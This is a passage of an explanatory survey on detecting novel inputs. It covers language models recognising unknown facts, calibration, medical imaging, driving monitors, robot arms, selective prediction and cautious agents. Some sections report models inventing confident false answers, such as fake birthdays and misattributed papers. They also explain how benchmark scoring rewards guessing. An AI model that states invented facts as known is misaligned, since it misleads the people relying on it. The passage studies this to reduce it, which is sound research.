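The threshold method's guarantee is consistent with the impossibility results because it limits only the share of novel inputs that the detector misses. The impossibility results concern total error, which includes false alarms, and the threshold method doesn't limit those. The method also needs a sample from the actual source of novel inputs, and the learner has no such sample in the settings that Fang and Garov studied.

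Unlabelled data collected in use can reveal only the kinds of novel input it contains. An object that appears in one input in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 10,000 unlabelled inputs.

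## Can language models tell when a question is beyond what they learned?

Large language models are the biggest example of self-supervised pretraining. They train on so much text that few questions concern a subject entirely missing from it. But a question can still go beyond what a model learned, for several reasons:

- **Unusual topic or style:** a classifier trained on film reviews receives a restaurant review.
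- **Unknown fact:** a user asks for the birthday of a little-known researcher.
- **No answer:** a user asks who directed a film that doesn't exist.

A score that measures how unusual a text looks will probably miss a question about a fact the model doesn't know, since the question may differ from thousands in the training data only in the name. Text in an unusual style may also score high even though the model handles it well.

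### Unusual topics and styles

Early research on unfamiliar text mostly studied topic and style. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares older text classifiers with BERT and RoBERTa, two models pretrained to fill in missing words. The researchers trained each classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then tested whether its maximum softmax probability could separate new film reviews from five other kinds of text, such as newsgroup posts and image captions. The table shows the AUROC for some of the classifiers. Word2vec and GloVe are lists of features for single words, and an LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text in order.

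| Classifier | Average over five kinds of text | Newsgroup posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word counts | 0.542 | 0.17 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 0.493 | 0.44 |
| Convolutional network with GloVe | 0.725 | 0.64 |
| BERT Large | 0.884 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa | 0.887 | 0.90 |

The classifier based on word counts was usually more confident about newsgroup posts than about film reviews. The pretrained models did much better but were still far from reliable. To catch 95% of the other texts, BERT Large had to flag 30.5% of the film reviews as well.

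Pretrained models also stayed more accurate. In one test, models learned to rate how similar two image captions were and then rated video captions. The LSTM's correlation with the correct ratings fell from 0.757 to 0.383, while RoBERTa's hardly changed (0.942 to 0.943). But RoBERTa's correlation fell from 0.913 to 0.755 when it trained on headlines and then rated other news sentences.

The amount of unlabelled text can't explain these differences, because GloVe learned from about 840 billion tokens of it and BERT from only 3 billion. GloVe gives each word the same features wherever it appears, whereas BERT's pretraining also teaches the network how words combine, which is probably more important. The networks also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

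*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) separates novel classes from changes of topic or style, which it calls background shift. It compares the maximum softmax probability of a RoBERTa classifier with the perplexity of GPT-2, an early language model fine-tuned on the ordinary texts without their labels:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Here T is the number of tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Unfamiliar text should have a higher perplexity than familiar text. The table shows the AUROC of both scores and, where the labels still apply, the classifier's accuracy.

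| Ordinary text | Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Softmax | Accuracy, ordinary to unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five categories of news | Other categories of news | 0.602 | 0.789 | New classes |
| Four categories of Wikipedia entry | Other categories | 0.754 | 0.888 | New classes |
| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | 0.987 | 0.575 | 93.8% to 94.4% |
| Sentence pairs from captions | Sentence pairs from other genres | 0.967 | 0.756 | 90.1% to 77.9% |

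Perplexity detected changes of style better than softmax, which was better at detecting new classes. A warning was needed for only one of the two changes of style, because accuracy fell by 12 points on the sentence pairs but did not fall on the business reviews.

Perplexity has the same weakness as the image models that gave plain pictures a high density, because any text that is easy to predict scores as familiar. Adding the phrase "and true is true" five times to the test sentences lowered its AUROC to 0.196. A simple word-count classifier that had examples of the altered text detected it perfectly.

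Features from newer models work better than these early scores. Barkley and colleagues used features from Qwen3 to detect unfamiliar requests. They could also update their score token by token as a request came in, although the score was unstable over the first few tokens.

### Features for known and unknown names

To detect an unknown fact, a system needs some sign of whether the model has learned anything about the subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one inside Gemma 2, a family of Google language models. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's internal state x as a sum of directions from a long learned list:

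x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

For any one input, most of the numbers a₁, a₂ and so on are zero, and the few active directions often correspond to recognisable concepts.

The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest. For each direction, they then compared how often it was active on known and unknown names:

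s = f_known − f_unknown

A direction active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two rates. The researchers looked for directions that separated known from unknown names across all four kinds of name, and found the best ones in the middle layers. One was active on known names such as "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another on unknown ones such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

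The researchers also tested the models on 283 song titles released after the training data ended. The "unknown" directions were active more often on these titles and the "known" ones less often. The test is small, and some of the titles may have appeared in earlier text.

The "20 Angry Men" example also shows that this signal can't distinguish an unknown fact from a question with no answer, because the same direction responds to obscure names and to names that don't exist. Telling a user that a film doesn't exist is quite different from telling them that the model doesn't know it.

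### Changing the features to change the answer

Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect the model's answers. They added a multiple of a direction to the model's internal state at the end of the name and the tokens that close the question:

x′ = x + αd

They tried this on the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, using 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost every question, while adding the "known" direction made it decline slightly less often. In one example, the unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but it made up an answer once the "known" direction was added.

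The added vectors were about twice as long as the internal state, so these tests show what the directions can do but not how much they normally matter. The researchers tested this more convincingly by altering the weights so that no layer could write to the "unknown" direction, which made the model decline far less often. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

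The researchers also found part of the mechanism. When the model answers a question about a player, attention in its later layers moves facts from the position of the name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. This attention is weaker for unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction weakened it for known names too, which makes the stored facts harder to retrieve.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which has had no chat training. Pretraining alone therefore taught the model to separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and chat training seems to have connected this to declining to answer. This is plausible, since Google reports that Gemma 2's later training included examples that encouraged it to decline.

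The connection between the model's internal features and its replies is incomplete, though. When the researchers asked the 2-billion-parameter model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, although its internal features were a better indication of whether it knew them.

### A default refusal and its misfires

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They built a replacement model whose features are easier to interpret, used it to form hypotheses, and tested them by changing features in the original model.

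Without the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" and a description of the game. This is what we would expect from next-token prediction, since text that begins this way nearly always goes on to name a sport. When a user asked the same question in a chat, the model replied that it had no definitive record of such a person. The researchers explain the difference as follows:

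1. Features that respond to chat-formatted questions in general activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default.
2. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. They also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.
3. If the name is familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress both groups, and the model answers.

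Strengthening the known-answer features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, such as chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes made it reply with something like "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline that question. The changes also generally had to be much larger than the features' normal activity to have an effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, and report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

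This mechanism can misfire. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image classification paper he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined to answer. Some of the known-entity features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline for him too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that recognising a name can be enough to switch off the default refusal, even if the model has learned nothing else about the person.

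Image classifiers fail in a similar way. Dietterich and Guyer's account of familiarity predicts that a familiar car in a picture can keep a classifier from detecting a novel vehicle beside it. Here, a familiar name keeps the language model from recognising that it doesn't know a fact. If this is right, invented answers may be most common for moderately well-known subjects, which are familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model hasn't learned the details.

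A feature that predicts whether a particular answer will be wrong would avoid this problem. Ferrando and colleagues found one in an older chat version of Gemma. Excluding questions the model declined to answer, the feature's activity just before the model answered separated questions it would get wrong from those it would get right with an AUROC of 0.732. The feature was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or uncertain information. The signal is useful but fairly weak, and the researchers needed examples of right and wrong answers to find it.

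### Confidence before and after later training

Another possible warning sign is the probability a model gives its own answer. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. Early results were mixed. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) found that BERT and RoBERTa classifiers were calibrated on familiar kinds of text, and that on unfamiliar kinds, older models had up to 3.5 times as much calibration error. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested three models that generate text, including GPT-2, and found that they were poorly calibrated when answering questions.

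Larger models did better. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt included a lettered list of the options. Without the list, a model has to split its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington".

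Pretraining encourages calibration because its loss is "proper", meaning that the true probability gives the lowest average loss. Suppose a certain word comes next 70% of the time, and the model gives it probability q. The average loss is:

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

This is 0.61 when q is 0.7, its lowest possible value, and 1.39 when q is 0.99. Overconfidence is therefore costly.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of later training, rewards answers that people prefer and gives the model no incentive to report true probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained this way was badly miscalibrated. Dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 before the softmax largely fixed this on three tests. For a choice between two answers with logits of 5 and 0, this lowers the probability of the preferred answer from 99.3% to 88.1%. The training had evidently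 made the probabilities too extreme but preserved much of the information in them. The researchers warn that more intensive training might do damage that this adjustment can't repair.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints charts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report that show the same pattern. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5.

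Not all training after pretraining harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B, measuring calibration over the meaning of an answer instead of its exact wording. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated. A version then trained to prefer some answers over others, using direct preference optimisation, was significantly miscalibrated. Pretraining and fine-tuning on example answers both use a proper loss, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities are correct, but preference optimisation does not. The paper's theory predicts good calibration only for base models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, so the prediction does not extend to models trained to reason at length.

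### Predicting success on new kinds of question

A well-calibrated model may still fail to identify questions beyond what it learned. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide which questions it should decline.

Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. The table shows how well the 52-billion-parameter model's predictions separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

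| Kind of question | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on the first four kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but poorly to stories. The word problems in the last row are the best test of generalisation, because neither version trained on them. Broader training helped there too, but it also changed the predictions from mostly underconfident to overconfident. So the ability to predict failure becomes less reliable on unfamiliar tasks, where users need it most.

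The predictions might reflect only how hard a question is in general, not what this particular model has learned. To check, the researchers compared two equally capable models pretrained on different data. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other model's, which suggests that the predictions contain some information about the model making them.

### Questions with no right option

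When none of the listed answers is right, a language model is like the street-scene classifier with no label for tuk-tuks. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by replacing the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 worked examples in the prompt didn't help.

Comparing options only shows which is best. The researchers got better results by giving the model one proposed answer at a time and asking whether it was true or false. On answers written by people, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

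Judging its own answers was harder, perhaps because a model tends to generate answers it already rates as plausible. Without worked examples, it usually gave them a probability near 50% of being correct. Showing it five of its own attempts at the same question improved its judgement considerably on short answers, but less on long ones. The improvement on short answers makes sense, since five different answers to a factual question strongly suggest that the model is guessing.

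These tests still give the model a fixed format for rejecting an answer. In an ordinary chat, the model has to detect a question's false premise without one. The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are active both when the model corrects a premise and when it reports a lack of information, so the two abilities may share a mechanism. But Lindsey and colleagues don't measure how reliably the model detects false premises.

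### Why a model might guess anyway

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers attribute such errors to both pretraining and the way developers score models.

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday that it never encountered. Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how often this happens. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large sample concern people whose birthday appears only once, then roughly 20% of future statements will concern people whose birthday hasn't appeared at all. A model that imitates the training text will keep stating birthdays for such people, and will nearly always be wrong. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies:

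error rate ≥ r − 2/m − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − δ

Here r is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. If r is 20%, m is 364 (as for birthdays) and N is 100 million, a perfectly calibrated model will be wrong at least 18% of the time. The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, so errors in real data could raise the rate further.

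This doesn't make invented answers inevitable. A model that always replies "I don't know" never invents anything, but it no longer matches the text it trained on, so δ is large. Pretraining may also give a model the information it needs to decline. When a well-calibrated model hasn't learned someone's birthday, it should spread its probability over many dates, and a system could treat that spread as a warning instead of picking a date.

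Better reasoning can fix some errors that have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and counted correctly. The question contained the information needed to answer it, but reasoning can't recover a fact, such as a birthday, that was never in the training data. The model then needs to look up the answer or decline.

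Most benchmarks are scored in a way that discourages language models from declining to answer. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains invented facts.

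They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The average score from answering is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, while a model that is 95% sure would gain half a point. They want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a separate test for invented answers would have little influence if all the main tests still rewarded guessing.

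The mathematics of the incentive to guess is simple and correct, but how much it explains depends on how closely developers tune their models to these benchmarks. Developers also train models to decline, as Google did with Gemma 2, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback have reduced some kinds of false answers. Later training can therefore make a model more likely to guess or more likely to decline. After such training, Claude 3.5 Haiku declined the question about Michael Batkin, which it would have answered with a guess after pretraining alone.

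## Does the warning work in medicine, driving and robotics, and what should a system do with it?

In a clinic or on a road, a warning about unusual inputs has to come early enough for someone to act on it, and it should single out the inputs that the system would otherwise get wrong. The best evidence comes from medicine, where rare diseases regularly provide novel classes and hospitals hold large collections of unlabelled images.

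### Skin conditions absent from training

Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, each with up to six photographs. They treated the 26 most common skin conditions as known. Each of the other 199 was too rare to learn reliably, but together rare conditions made up about a fifth of the cases in the wider dataset. The researchers put 68 of the rare conditions in the training set and kept 65 others for the final test, so the classifier had no labelled examples of the conditions it had to flag.

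Training on some rare conditions to detect others is a form of outlier exposure. The researchers gave each of the 68 rare conditions its own output and used their total probability as the novelty score:

U(x) = Σ p_c(x), summed over the rare conditions c

Suppose the model gives an unfamiliar rash a probability of 0.40 for eczema, 0.15 for the other common conditions combined, and 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 for three rare ones. Eczema is the most probable single answer, but the rare conditions add up to 0.45, which is a reason to doubt it. An extra loss term trained the model to get the rare conditions' total right even when it chose the wrong rare condition.

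The table compares four ways of pretraining the same kind of network. JFT is a labelled collection of several hundred million ordinary photographs. MICLe is a version of SimCLR that matches different photos of the same patient's case instead of two copies of one photo. SimCLR and MICLe used the training images and about 271,000 unlabelled skin photos, mostly from clinics in Australia and New Zealand.

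| Pretraining | AUROC, one shared output for all rare conditions | AUROC, one output per rare condition | Accuracy on known conditions, one output per rare condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet labels | 0.747 | 0.770 | 69.7% |
| JFT labels | 0.756 | 0.794 | 74.0% |
| SimCLR | 0.752 | 0.772 | 69.0% |
| MICLe | 0.767 | 0.788 | 70.7% |

MICLe did best with a shared output and JFT with separate ones, but both differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. Self-supervision therefore did not clearly beat labels, but it matched them with far fewer images, which is useful to a hospital with many unlabelled photos. The SimCLR network started from weights trained on ImageNet labels, so this wasn't a test of self-supervision alone.

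Models seem to learn different things from the two kinds of pretraining. The best group of five that the researchers found among 40 trained models had three JFT models and two MICLe models. It reached an AUROC of 0.830, compared with 0.816 for five JFT models and 0.805 for five MICLe models.

Training on examples of rare conditions mattered more than the choice of pretraining. With the JFT network, the AUROC rose from 0.721 with no rare conditions in training to 0.774 with 34 and 0.794 with all 68, and was still rising. Even the best group of models scored a known condition as more novel than an unseen one in about one pair in six. The group did better on unseen conditions that could cause permanent harm or death if left untreated (0.892), though there were only 64 such test cases.

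### Accuracy at new hospitals

A hospital may also want a model trained elsewhere to diagnose known diseases correctly in its own patients. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (Azizi, Culp and colleagues, 2022) tested this on six tasks. The baseline was a network pretrained on JFT's labels and fine-tuned on labelled medical images. The paper's method, REMEDIS, added a stage of SimCLR training on unlabelled medical images before the fine-tuning. The table shows how both networks did in the original setting and in a new one from which they had no labels. The score is AUROC for the diagnosis in every task except skin, where it is how often the right condition was among the model's three best guesses.

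| Task | New setting | Baseline, original → new | REMEDIS, original → new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin conditions | Australia instead of the US | 0.923 → 0.755 | 0.926 → 0.763 |
| Swelling of the retina | Australia instead of Thailand | 0.891 → 0.718 | 0.902 → 0.731 |
| Chest X-rays | Another collection of X-rays | 0.816 → 0.785 | 0.833 → 0.798 |
| Cancer in lymph nodes | Bowel cancer instead of breast cancer | 0.916 → 0.791 | 0.954 → 0.876 |
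| Survival with bowel cancer | Later patients, same institution | 0.699 → 0.664 | 0.748 → 0.712 |
| Breast cancer from mammograms | The US instead of the UK | 0.869 → 0.711 | 0.870 → 0.725 |

REMEDIS was better in all six new settings, but it mostly improved the model everywhere instead of making it more robust to the change. For five of the tasks, the drop from the original setting to the new one differed by at most 0.014 between the two networks. The drop shrank a lot only in the lymph-node task, from 0.125 to 0.078. The unlabelled slides for that task covered 32 types of cancer, which may have helped with the move from breast to bowel cancer.

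Labels from the new hospital still helped more than self-supervision did. Retraining REMEDIS on all the available Australian labels raised its score on skin conditions from 0.763 to 0.864. However, REMEDIS needed fewer new labels than the baseline did. On chest X-rays, it reached the lower end of clinicians' performance with 1,179 labelled examples from the new setting, whereas the baseline needed 2,630. Azizi and colleagues used existing records, so the study doesn't show how the models would affect patients. It also can't separate the effect of the self-supervised task from that of extra medical images.

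More specialised pretraining doesn't always help. *Going beyond H&E and Oncology* tested 13 encoders on tissue from patients with autoimmune diseases, using stains that differ from those in most cancer slides. Encoders pretrained on pathology slides did not significantly outperform ones pretrained on ImageNet.

### Rare cancers and newer encoders

Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, tested encoders that had learned to match images of tissue with text. Their novelty score, ZIO, requires no further training. For each known disease, a developer supplies one slide and the disease's name, and the encoder turns both into features of length 1. ZIO averages the two and rescales the result:

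w = (½w_slide + ½w_text) / ‖½w_slide + ½w_text‖

A new slide counts as familiar if its features point in nearly the same direction as w for at least one known disease.

The known classes were the two most common types of non-small-cell lung cancer, and the novel slides showed other lung conditions. The table compares ZIO with the best other score reported for each test.

| Novel slides | ZIO, AUROC | Best other score, AUROC |
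| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-cancerous findings, such as calcification | 0.976 | 0.752 |
| Benign conditions that resemble cancer | 0.973 | 0.818 |
| Rare lung cancers | 0.870 | 0.797 |

The rare cancers were the hardest to detect and probably the ones a hospital would least want to miss. The known and novel slides in this table came from different collections, so differences in preparation may have made detection easier. But ZIO also did well when both came from the same collection, with an AUROC of 0.951 for breast cancer and 0.987 for bowel cancer, although its FPR@95 for breast cancer was 25%.

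The other methods used the same encoder, but most computed their scores from a second network trained to tell the known cancers apart. That network may have discarded features that would have revealed a third disease. ZIO's large lead is therefore partly evidence for using the pretrained features directly. The study doesn't compare these encoders with ones trained only on labels, so it can't show which kind of pretraining gives better warnings.

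Training with labels can be enough to detect very obvious novelty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* describes a filter that rejects images other than chest X-rays. A network trained to tell healthy X-rays from abnormal ones caught more of these images than an autoencoder trained without labels. An autoencoder is a much simpler form of self-supervision than the methods behind current encoders, so this result is weak evidence about those methods.

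### Monitoring a car's camera

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor that works alongside the driving model. The monitor uses a pretrained encoder to extract features from the driving model's training images, fits a density model to those features, and warns when the features of a new camera image have low density under that model. It responds to both unknown objects and changed conditions such as lighting. Keser and colleagues consider the approach promising.

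The monitor doesn't use any information from the driving model, which makes it easy to add to an existing system. But two driving models trained on the same images would get identical warnings in fog, even if only one drove well in it. A monitor like this measures how unusual an image is, so a developer still has to find out how often unusual images lead to mistakes.

### Harmless and dangerous novelty

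In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) measured this difference with a simulated robot arm. They trained the arm by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to pick up a box and move it to a target, and it succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts. They then changed the task in five ways without retraining the arm, and counted an attempt as dangerous if the box fell to the floor or dropped onto the table from more than 10 cm.

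The researchers tested three detectors and counted a warning as timely if stopping the arm at that moment would still have prevented the fall. The detector that gave the most timely warnings predicted what would happen after each movement and used its prediction error as the novelty score. The researchers set the threshold so that 99% of time steps in the ordinary task passed as familiar. The table shows this detector's results for 100 attempts at each changed task.

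| Change | Successful attempts | Dangerous attempts | AUROC for detecting the change | Dangerous attempts flagged in time | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
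| Moving box | 44 | 68 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

With the larger box, the detector recognised the change almost perfectly but was nearly useless for predicting which attempts would end badly, because it flagged 98% of the dangerous attempts and 98% of the harmless ones. With the moving box, it recognised the change just as well but usually too late. On average across the five changes, the three detectors flagged between 52% and 65% of dangerous attempts in time, with false-alarm rates of 81% to 85%.

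Every attempt in the table involved a real change, so even the false alarms were responses to something new, but the arm coped with many of the changes. Setting the threshold for single time steps also stops more attempts unnecessarily, because one alarm is enough to stop an attempt. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of steps and its errors are independent, about 40% of ordinary 50-step attempts will contain at least one false alarm.

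The detectors received 25 numbers describing the positions and movements of the arm and the box, not features from a pretrained encoder. An encoder with a camera could probably recognise a sphere before the arm touched it, so the warning would come earlier. But recognising the sphere wouldn't show whether the arm could hold it, because predicting that requires information about the arm's own successes and failures.

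### Choosing which inputs to answer

Selective prediction judges a warning by the mistakes it prevents. The system answers some inputs and declines the rest. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers:

coverage = inputs answered / all inputs

risk = wrong answers / inputs answered

Suppose a classifier mislabels three of ten road images, two showing tuk-tuks and one showing an ordinary car half hidden by a bus. The seven it labels correctly include a car at night. A novelty score ranks one tuk-tuk as the most unusual image, followed by the car at night and then the other tuk-tuk. The classifier is least confident about the hidden car, followed by one tuk-tuk and then an ordinary image that it labelled correctly. It confidently labels the other tuk-tuk as a car.

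| Images answered | Wrong answers if it declines the most novel first | Wrong answers if it declines the least confident first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3 (30%) | 3 (30%) |
| 9 | 2 (22%) | 2 (22%) |
| 8 | 2 (25%) | 1 (13%) |
| 7 | 1 (14%) | 1 (14%) |

After three refusals, both scores leave the same risk but different mistakes. The novelty score has missed the hidden car, and the confidence score has missed the tuk-tuk. A score that ranked all three mistakes first would have reduced the risk to zero at the same coverage.

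Li and colleagues criticise confidence scores for measuring uncertainty about the label instead of novelty. But that uncertainty is useful for selective prediction, because it is good for a model to decline an ambiguous photo even if the object is familiar. The scores still fail when the classifier is confidently wrong.

A developer also has to decide how much coverage to give up. Guha Roy and colleagues assigned a cost of 1 to a wrong diagnosis and 0.5 to declining a case with a known condition. Declining a case with an unseen condition cost nothing. Suppose a case has a probability q of being an unseen condition, and the model is right with probability a if the condition is known. The expected costs are:

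answering: 1 − (1 − q)a

declining: (1 − q)/2

The best group of models was right about 76% of the time on known conditions (a = 0.76). At that accuracy, answering has a lower average loss than declining only when q is below about 21%. At q = 0.3, for example, the average loss is 0.47 for answering and 0.35 for declining.

In the skin test, the total penalty was lowest at a threshold that caught 92% of the unseen conditions. But unseen conditions made up 44% of the test cases, about twice the share of rare conditions in the wider dataset. A clinic with fewer unseen conditions would probably do better with a less cautious threshold, since a larger share of its warnings would be false alarms. The penalties are only rough estimates, though a dermatologist checked them, and failing to diagnose a dangerous condition can be far worse than giving a wrong answer about a mild one.

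### What to do after a warning

The simplest response to a warning is to abstain, which works well when waiting does little harm. A skin classifier can decline to name a condition and tell the patient to see a doctor. A moving car can't simply stop giving outputs, so it needs a fallback action, such as pulling over, as Dietterich suggested.

The fallback also has to be safe in the new situation. Haider and colleagues tested the simplest fallback for their robot arm, which was to stop moving. They replayed each dangerous attempt and stopped the arm at earlier and earlier steps until the box no longer fell dangerously. Stopping early enough would have prevented 124 of 130 dangerous events in the four changes where the box did not move by itself, but only 27 of 68 with the moving box. The arm usually had to stop 10 to 20 steps beforehand, so a better fallback could make a late warning more useful.

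A system can ask a person for information it lacks, but the person needs time to understand the situation and respond. False alarms use up this time, especially when novel inputs are rare. Warnings can also lead to longer-term fixes. If a hospital's system gives a run of warnings after a new scanner arrives, for example, the developers might collect labels and retrain the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) recommends that developers plan in advance how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its impact and fix its cause.

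### The case for cautious agents

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* builds a wider research agenda around these responses. He argues that many failures of AI systems come from misgeneralisation, meaning wrong behaviour when conditions differ from those in training. Developers presumably wouldn't deploy a system that had behaved badly in training, so when a deployed system behaves badly, the cause is often some difference between training and use. One of his examples is a self-driving car that failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, which investigators found had contributed to a fatal collision.

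More varied training would help, but Plaut doesn't think it can solve the problem, because no training set covers every situation and the world keeps changing. Better generalisation can't fully solve it either, since the training data sometimes leave the right action open. Suppose a robot has learned to make coffee on a clear worktop and then finds a vase in its way. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase is bad. Human supervision of every action would be too slow and need too many people. Plaut therefore wants the system itself to recognise unfamiliar or uncertain situations, ask for help, and act cautiously until help arrives.

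His group tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, so it had apparently learned to reach the wall. They then let the agent hand control to an expert and compared ways of deciding when to hand over. Handing over when the agent's most probable action had a low probability worked fairly well. An ensemble and a detector that draws a boundary around familiar inputs, both more elaborate methods, did no better than handing over at random.

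Asking for help with a fixed small probability at every step was also among the best methods. It works because the agent is more likely to ask on levels that take a long time, which suggests that it is stuck. But this depends on the wrong goal being harmless to pursue. If touching the wall killed the agent, it would often die before getting help.

Results with language models are more encouraging. Plaut's group gave 12 models 144 simulated tool-use tasks and told them to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. On scales from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and average helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Another language model gave the scores. The experiment also didn't compare this instruction with a general reminder to be safe, so the improvement may have come partly from mentioning safety rather than from the option to quit.

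The agenda also includes theorems about when caution can succeed. If an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to none, and can learn only by trying, no method can guarantee a good result. Plaut's group proved that an agent can do nearly as well as a human mentor, even when mistakes are permanent, if it asks the mentor about situations that are far from everything it has experienced. Both the number of questions and the total reward lost compared with the mentor grow more slowly than time. For example, if the number of questions equalled the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 questions in 10,000 steps (1%) and 1,000 in a million (0.1%).

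A later theorem covers agents with no mentor. The agent can either take a fallback action with a reward of zero or follow its trained behaviour, which might go badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. The theorem assumes that the reward for the trained behaviour can't drop suddenly as situations become less familiar. Suppose this reward is 1 in a fully familiar situation and falls by at most 2 for each unit of distance from it. The reward is then at least 0.4 at a distance of 0.3 and at least −0.2 at 0.6, so the agent can explore less familiar situations while limiting the harm from its mistakes.

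Both results assume that the agent can measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is. Plaut calls this assumption unrealistic for the theorem with a mentor. A pretrained encoder might provide a useful approximate distance, but only if situations that call for different actions also have different features. In CoinRun, the features would have to change when a small coin moved.

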